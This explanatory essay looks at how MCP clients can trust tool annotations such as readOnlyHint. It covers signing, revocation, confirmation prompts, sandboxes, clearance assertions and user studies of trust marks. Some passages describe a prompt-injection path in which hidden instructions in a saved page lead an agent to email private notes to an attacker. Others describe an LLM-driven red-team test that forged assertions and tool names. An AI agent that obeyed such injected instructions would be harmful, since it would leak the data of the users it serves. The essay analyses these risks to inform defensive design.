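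The delay ranged from one day to 1,553 days, with a mean of 171.4 days and a median of 38. Industry rules at the time gave authorities seven days after a report to revoke a certificate, unless the owner gave them good reason to wait. Kim and colleagues couldn't tell whether authorities had broken the rule or had not heard about the malware. The sample also leaves out the worst cases, the certificates that authorities never revoked.

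The example's one day for confirmation, decision and publication was therefore optimistic. In more recent data, Zhao and colleagues found an average of 51 days between the signing of malware and its first detection by antivirus engines, and 66 days when the signer had used a stolen key. The two studies cover different samples, so their averages can't simply be added, but either average is thousands of times longer than a five-minute cache. Some of the delay that Kim and colleagues measured may also be a detection problem, because an antivirus company can know about signed malware long before the certificate authority does.

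Kim and colleagues also estimated how much abuse went unseen, using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If two sources independently find n₁ and n₂ certificates that have signed malware, and p of these appear in both, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / p

For example, if one source lists 100 such certificates, the other lists 80, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 400. Applied to data from the security company Symantec and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, the method gave an estimate of between 1,004 and 1,786 unrevoked certificates that had been used to sign malware, depending on the week. This was on average 2.74 times the number found in the two sources combined. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

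Many revocations didn't work properly. Of 891 soft-revoked certificates, 45 had revocation dates set too late, by up to 1,019 days, which left 250 malicious files valid. (The paper's summary gives 62 certificates and 402 files.) Another 788 certificates listed no address where a client could check their status. For 19 others, the certificate authority's revocation list showed them as revoked while its status service reported them as good. Windows accepted malware signed with these certificates because it checked the status service first and then didn't check the list.

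Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that certificate authorities had revoked only 2,072 (17.6%) of 11,797 certificates used to sign malware. Among the 1,354 revoked certificates with timestamped malware samples, 24% had the wrong revocation date. That isn't necessarily worse than in 2017, because the earlier data also included revoked certificates that had never signed malware.

About 39% of the unrevoked certificates could no longer be revoked. Windows normally accepts a revocation notice only if the certificate's issuer signed it. If the issuer's own certificate has expired or the company has closed, nobody can produce a notice that Windows will accept. Timestamps keep the old malware signatures valid. MCPS should avoid this problem because clients must reject an expired passport, but publishers will have to re-sign their definitions whenever they get a new passport.

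### When the status service is unreachable

Windows usually accepts a program when it can't check for revocation. MCPS clients that check for revocation must refuse the passport instead. Refusing is the better choice if

r × H > c

where r is the chance that the authority has revoked the publisher, H is the harm from accepting a revoked one, and c is the cost of refusing the call. If r is 1 in 10,000 and H is $1,000, accepting costs 10 cents on average. If a refused call costs the user 50 cents in lost time, accepting is cheaper.

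This assumes that outages have nothing to do with revocation. But a thief who controls the user's network connection can block the status check. If thieves caused one in 100 failed checks, the expected harm would be $10, and refusing would be much cheaper. Kim and colleagues recommend that Windows refuse too.

However, refusing lets an attacker disable tools without stealing anything. Flooding one Trust Authority's status service with traffic could stop every L4 tool that depends on it, including those of honest publishers. Clients could keep working through short outages by saving status answers longer. Saving them for an hour instead of five minutes would add 55 minutes to the nine-day window, or 0.4%. By this arithmetic, the MCPS default is stricter than necessary, although a thief who expected the revocation could do a lot of damage in those 55 minutes.

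Industry rules for Windows software offer a compromise, treating a program as unsigned if its status is unavailable. An MCP client could similarly keep `search_notes` available but ignore its hints and ask for confirmation until the status service returned. Confirmation would help most when the request makes a tool's effects clear, as with deleting a named file. It would help less with `search_notes`, because a user who approves a search still can't see what the server does with the notes.

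## How far a signed declaration can justify skipping a confirmation

If a client believes `readOnlyHint: true` and skips the confirmation, the user saves a little time but bears the loss if the hint is false. Skipping is reasonable when

q × L < C

where q is the chance that the declaration is false, L is the resulting loss and C is the cost of asking.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies the same kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the chance that the user wanted an appointment and used that estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask first or create one. An unwanted appointment was usually worse than an unwanted question, but if the user did want an appointment, asking was worse than just creating it. The program therefore needed two thresholds, one between doing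 nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. An MCP client similarly chooses whether to refuse a call, ask the user about it or make it.

A client usually decides once whether to rely on a hint for many calls, so both sides of the comparison should cover the same period. Someone who searches 20 times a day would see 600 prompts in a 30-day month. If each prompt takes five cents' worth of the user's time, asking costs $30 a month. If losing the notes would cost the user $2,000, skipping the prompts is reasonable as long as the chance of a false hint is below 30/2,000, or 1.5%.

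### Three cases for `search_notes`

The chances below are invented and apply to one month of use.

| | Unsigned, unknown server | Signed, unknown key | Signed by a known company, with audited code and working revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the definition | 1% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| The publisher is lying | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The publisher is mistaken | 3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Different code is running | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
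| Chance of a false hint, at most (q) | 10% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| Loss (L) | $2,000 | $2,000 | $600 |
| Expected loss (q × L) | $200 | $190 | $5.40 |
| Cost of asking (C) | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Decision | Ask | Ask | Skip |

A signature from an unknown key helps very little. It only lets the client detect later changes by someone who doesn't have that key.

In the third case, the signature nearly eliminates the risk of alteration. The company is less likely to lie because it has a business to lose, and the audit makes an honest mistake less likely. Revocation reduces the loss. If a bad version destroyed notes at a steady rate and clients stopped calling it after nine days, the exposure window in the earlier example, the user would lose $600 worth of notes instead of $2,000. If the tool deleted everything on the first call, revocation would save nothing, but the expected loss would still be only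 $18.

According to the table, the signature removes only one percentage point of risk, but it also links the definition to the company. Without that link, the client couldn't use the company's reputation or the audit as evidence about this definition.

None of these safeguards reduces the chance of a false hint to zero, so the client shouldn't skip the confirmation when the possible loss is above C/q. Suppose the notes include a firm's only copy of records worth $1 million, and a single search could destroy them. Even with a known company and audited code, the expected loss is 0.9% of $1 million, or $9,000. Skipping would be reasonable only if the chance of a false hint were below about one in 33,000.

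### What a confirmation can catch

So far the rule assumes that a user who sees a prompt will notice the problem. If users notice only a share d of the bad calls, asking is better than skipping when

d × q × L > C

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an agent's action may not contain the information a user needs to judge it. For example, a prompt for `search_notes` looks the same whether or not the server deletes notes. If users would stop only 10% of the bad calls, asking about the unsigned tool prevents $20 of expected loss and costs $30. Skipping the confirmation is then cheaper, but the user still faces an expected loss of $200. If the tool is worth $50 a month to the user, the best choice is not to use it.

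People also stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code is in that script.

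A history of approvals is weak evidence that a user trusts a tool. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to asking the user in many commercial agents is an automatic review by a language model, and users may have little or no control over that review.

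The best argument for using hints to skip confirmations is that needless prompts may teach people to click "allow". If they do, removing 600 prompts about harmless searches could make the user more likely to read the one about deleting notes.

Clients can also ask less often without relying on hints. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when to interrupt a task with many steps, which Horvitz's model of single decisions doesn't cover. In the study, 48 people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Compared with checking only at the end, checking at selected points cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. But the paper's model minimizes time and assumes that users can go back and redo a faulty step, which they can't do if the step destroyed the only copy of a note.

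### Losses that a true hint allows

A read-only tool can still leak data. In *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks why ChatGPT requests confirmation every time it calls a read-only tool. A respondent gives this risk as the reason that read-only tools aren't automatically exempt. A model decides whether to ask based on the whole conversation, and the respondent calls this model "pretty intentionally cautious" and says that work on tuning it continues.

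The risk also depends on which other tools are available. Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post on annotations cites the developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An accurately annotated `search_notes` can supply the private data. If the notes include a saved web page with hidden instructions and the agent also has an email tool, the agent might send the notes to an attacker. This could happen even if every hint is accurate, so a client that skips confirmations for `search_notes` may need to apply stricter checks to email once the search results are in the model's context.

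### Three policies for clients

When the MCP project first discussed annotations, Basil Hosmer's position was that clients should ignore declarations from untrusted servers. The best argument for this policy is that a dishonest server then gains nothing by lying. The policy also fits the first two cases above, where the hint is too unreliable to justify skipping a confirmation. But it means that honest but unknown publishers can't spare their users any prompts, and the client still needs some way to decide which servers to trust.

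In April 2026, Stacklok proposed basing policy on declarations from vetted publishers. This is a vendor's view, since the company offers a curated registry of MCP servers and a gateway that applies policies to them. Stacklok already checks each server's signatures and build provenance, and it proposes also inspecting the source code to confirm that each hint matches what the tool does. A customer could then automatically approve read-only tools from the registry, require a person's approval for destructive ones, and block tools that reach the outside world in any session that has used private data.

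The main advantage is that one careful review can serve many customers, most of whom would never read the code themselves. Review can also catch ordinary mistakes. OpenAI lists incorrect or missing labels as a common reason for rejecting submissions to its directory. But Stacklok says a tool marked read-only "should be proven to not write to any external state", which is very hard to do when the tool calls an outside service. Stacklok's article doesn't report how often the company's reviewers are wrong. It is also unclear whether the reviews have begun. The main text calls checking annotations the "natural next step", but the questions and answers below it say the company has already checked the annotations in its registry.

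When a server is untrusted, the March post recommends that the client display the server's hints to help people understand their tools, but rely for safety on controls that work regardless of what the server declares. For example, an operating system can open the notes file as read-only, so that a local version of `search_notes` can't change it even if the tool's hint is false.

The Agentic AI Foundation describes such a setup at GitHub. The MCP server for its agent workflows is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions handles anything that writes, and a gateway controls which tools an agent can see. Limiting what an agent can do can also replace some confirmation prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval 84% less often when it could automatically approve actions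 inside a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. The paper cautions that this works only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

A backup can also reduce the expected loss more than a signature can. If restoring the notes takes $50 worth of the user's time, the expected loss from the unsigned tool falls from $200 to $5, and the client can skip the confirmation without relying on the hint. A backup doesn't help if the tool leaks the notes. Enforcement also requires a party other than the tool's publisher. If the note company runs `search_notes` on its own machines, a read-only token restricts the tool only if the company's own software enforces it.

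According to the March post, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large organizations want more annotations than MCP has. The policies can be combined, for example by running tools in a sandbox and using hints from vetted publishers.

### Hint or contract?

The March post also suggests a test for proposed annotations. A hint should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. If a field is valuable only when it is true, the proposal is "asking for a contract", meaning a guarantee that software enforces. That guarantee should come from the authorization system, the connection or the software that runs the tool.

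The maintainers wrote the test for new fields, but it also works on existing ones. The answer depends on what the client does with the field.

| Field | Client's use of it | Result if the field is wrong | What the use requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Group tools in a menu | A tool appears in the wrong group | Hint |
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Skip the confirmation | A tool changes data without asking | Contract |
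| `destructiveHint: true` | Show a warning | The user sees a needless warning | Hint |
| `idempotentHint: true` | Retry after a lost reply | A payment may go through twice | Contract |

By this test, the best-known use of `readOnlyHint` relies too heavily on a hint. Signing the hint doesn't make it a contract in the maintainers' sense, because a signature doesn't stop the tool from writing data.

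The test is stricter than the decision rule, which allows a client to act on a field that is occasionally wrong if the loss is small. A client could reasonably skip confirmation for a signed `search_notes` when the user has a backup, but still require an enforced limit for the $1 million records. The test is more useful to protocol designers, because they can't know how much each user has to lose.

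### Signed clearance assertions

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a working system that uses signatures to decide which servers an agent may contact and a separate list to decide which tools it may call. Metere's company, Enclawed, built it so that its agent could use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without gaining access to every tool they offer.

A server publishes a signed document, called a clearance assertion, at a fixed address on its website. The note company's might look like this:

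```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "example.notes",
  "publisher": "notes-company",
  "version": "2.0.0",
  "clearance": "internal",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["notes.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "notes-company-2026",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The signature covers every field except itself. The clearance indicates how sensitive the data sent to the server may be, on a fixed scale such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. The document contains no tool names, descriptions or behavior hints, so it includes no claim that `search_notes` is read-only.

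Before using the server, the client checks in order that:

1. the document is well formed and declares an MCP server;
2. it has a signature and identifies the signing key;
3. the key is on the client's own list of trusted keys;
4. the key hasn't expired;
5. the list allows this key to vouch for the stated clearance;
6. the signature is valid;
7. the clearance is at least as high as the client requires;
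8. the server's address is among the allowed hosts, if the document names any.

The fifth check prevents a publisher from raising its own level. If the client's operator has approved the note company's key only up to "internal", the company can't get a higher level by signing a document that claims one. The last check prevents another server from reusing a copied document, but only if the publisher has filled in the field it checks.

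Passing these checks admits the server but doesn't authorize its tools. For each server, the operator keeps a closed list of the tools the agent may call. If the list contains `search_notes` but not `purge_notes`, the client blocks a call to `purge_notes` before sending anything over the network, even if the server offers the tool and a hidden instruction has led the model to request it. The client repeats the clearance check on every call.

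The tool list provides most of the protection in Metere's main example. Google doesn't publish clearance assertions, so for Gmail the software skips the eight checks and relies on a signed file that comes with Enclawed's own connector. The tool list still applies, and it lets the agent search messages and create drafts but not delete the mailbox. If a clearance check fails, the free version of the software warns the operator and lets them decide whether to continue, while the stricter version refuses the connection.

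Metere tested the system with a language model acting as the attacker. The model produced 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list and 14,378 forged assertions. The software rejected them all, as expected, because the list requires an exact match and the model had no trusted signing key. Attacks written for an earlier version were more informative because they exposed a weakness in how the software tied a document to a server's address.

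None of these tests shows whether an approved tool behaves as declared. Metere places misbehavior by an admitted server and tools that change after admission outside the design's scope, and leaves revocation to future work. The strict version locks its list of trusted keys at startup, which stops an attacker from adding a key but apparently also prevents the operator from removing a stolen one without a restart.

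In the decision rule, the clearance level limits how much harm a leak could do, and the tool list excludes the most dangerous tools. Neither changes the chance that the hint on `search_notes` is false. But an operator who reviewed a tool before adding it to the list could record a separate judgment that it is read-only, and the client could use that instead of the server's hint.

### How people read a "verified" mark

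Users who are shown that a tool is signed may take "verified" to mean "safe". The best evidence for this concern comes from web browsers, where the padlock next to an address means that the connection is encrypted and leads to the domain shown, but not that the site is trustworthy.

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Only 11% gave connection security as the padlock's sole meaning, while 51% thought it meant that entering data on the site was safe. The researchers also showed participants a mock online shop, randomly including or removing the padlock. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% without it, although nothing about the shop itself had changed. Separately, RTÉ reports a survey in which 63% of 463 people said they knew or thought they knew what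 the padlock meant, but only 7% gave the correct meaning.

Google has since replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral settings icon. Most phishing sites also use encrypted connections, so they displayed the same padlock as honest sites (iTnews, *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*).

Marks that identify a person or company have similar problems. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 299 Americans for *Account Verification on Social Media*, soon after Twitter began selling its blue check mark without requiring proof of identity. More than half thought Twitter still required it. Someone had already used a paid check mark to impersonate the drug company Eli Lilly and announce that insulin was free. But people who misunderstand how an account gets a mark don't necessarily believe everything it posts. The paper cites two studies from 2019 in which Twitter's verification marks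 didn't make posts more credible.

A client could replace "verified" with a more precise message, such as "Signed by Notes Company (notes.example). Nobody has checked what this tool does." The name in the message would at least have to be accurate. In the rejection notice that Hyunje_kim quotes, OpenAI also asked the developer to change the displayed name to match the verified one.

But naming the publisher may not help much. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, studied certificates that made Chrome show a company's legal name beside the web address. For two weeks, Chrome hid the name from 1% of users and kept it for a control group of the same size. Most measures of behavior didn't change significantly. The researchers also tested 14 variations of the browser's name and address display, and none significantly improved people's understanding of a login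 page's identity or security. The Chrome experiment measured what people did on real sites, so it is better evidence of everyday behavior than the padlock survey, which prompted people to think about trust.

Adding detail can also backfire. In the padlock survey, only 17% of the participants who noticed that the icon was missing said they would continue with their order. After they saw a page explaining that the connection was secure, 78% said they would. That page didn't warn them that nobody had checked the shop, and none of these studies tested such a warning. A client's designers would need to find out whether people read the second sentence of the message or stop at "Signed by".

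A client could instead show nothing when a signature is valid and warn the user when something goes wrong. Thompson and colleagues consider prominent warnings more promising than passive marks of approval. Because almost no MCP tools are signed, a warning on every unsigned tool would soon become another prompt that people ignore. The client could warn only when a signature fails, or when a familiar tool has a new key or has lost its signature.

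When the client does ask for confirmation, it can give the user evidence to check, which is more useful than a mark. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* draws on earlier research to argue that aids should make a conclusion easier to check, not just assert it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user could recover from an action. For `search_notes`, the prompt could state that the client saved a copy of the notes a minute ago and include a button to open it, so the user could check the claim without knowing anything about the publisher.
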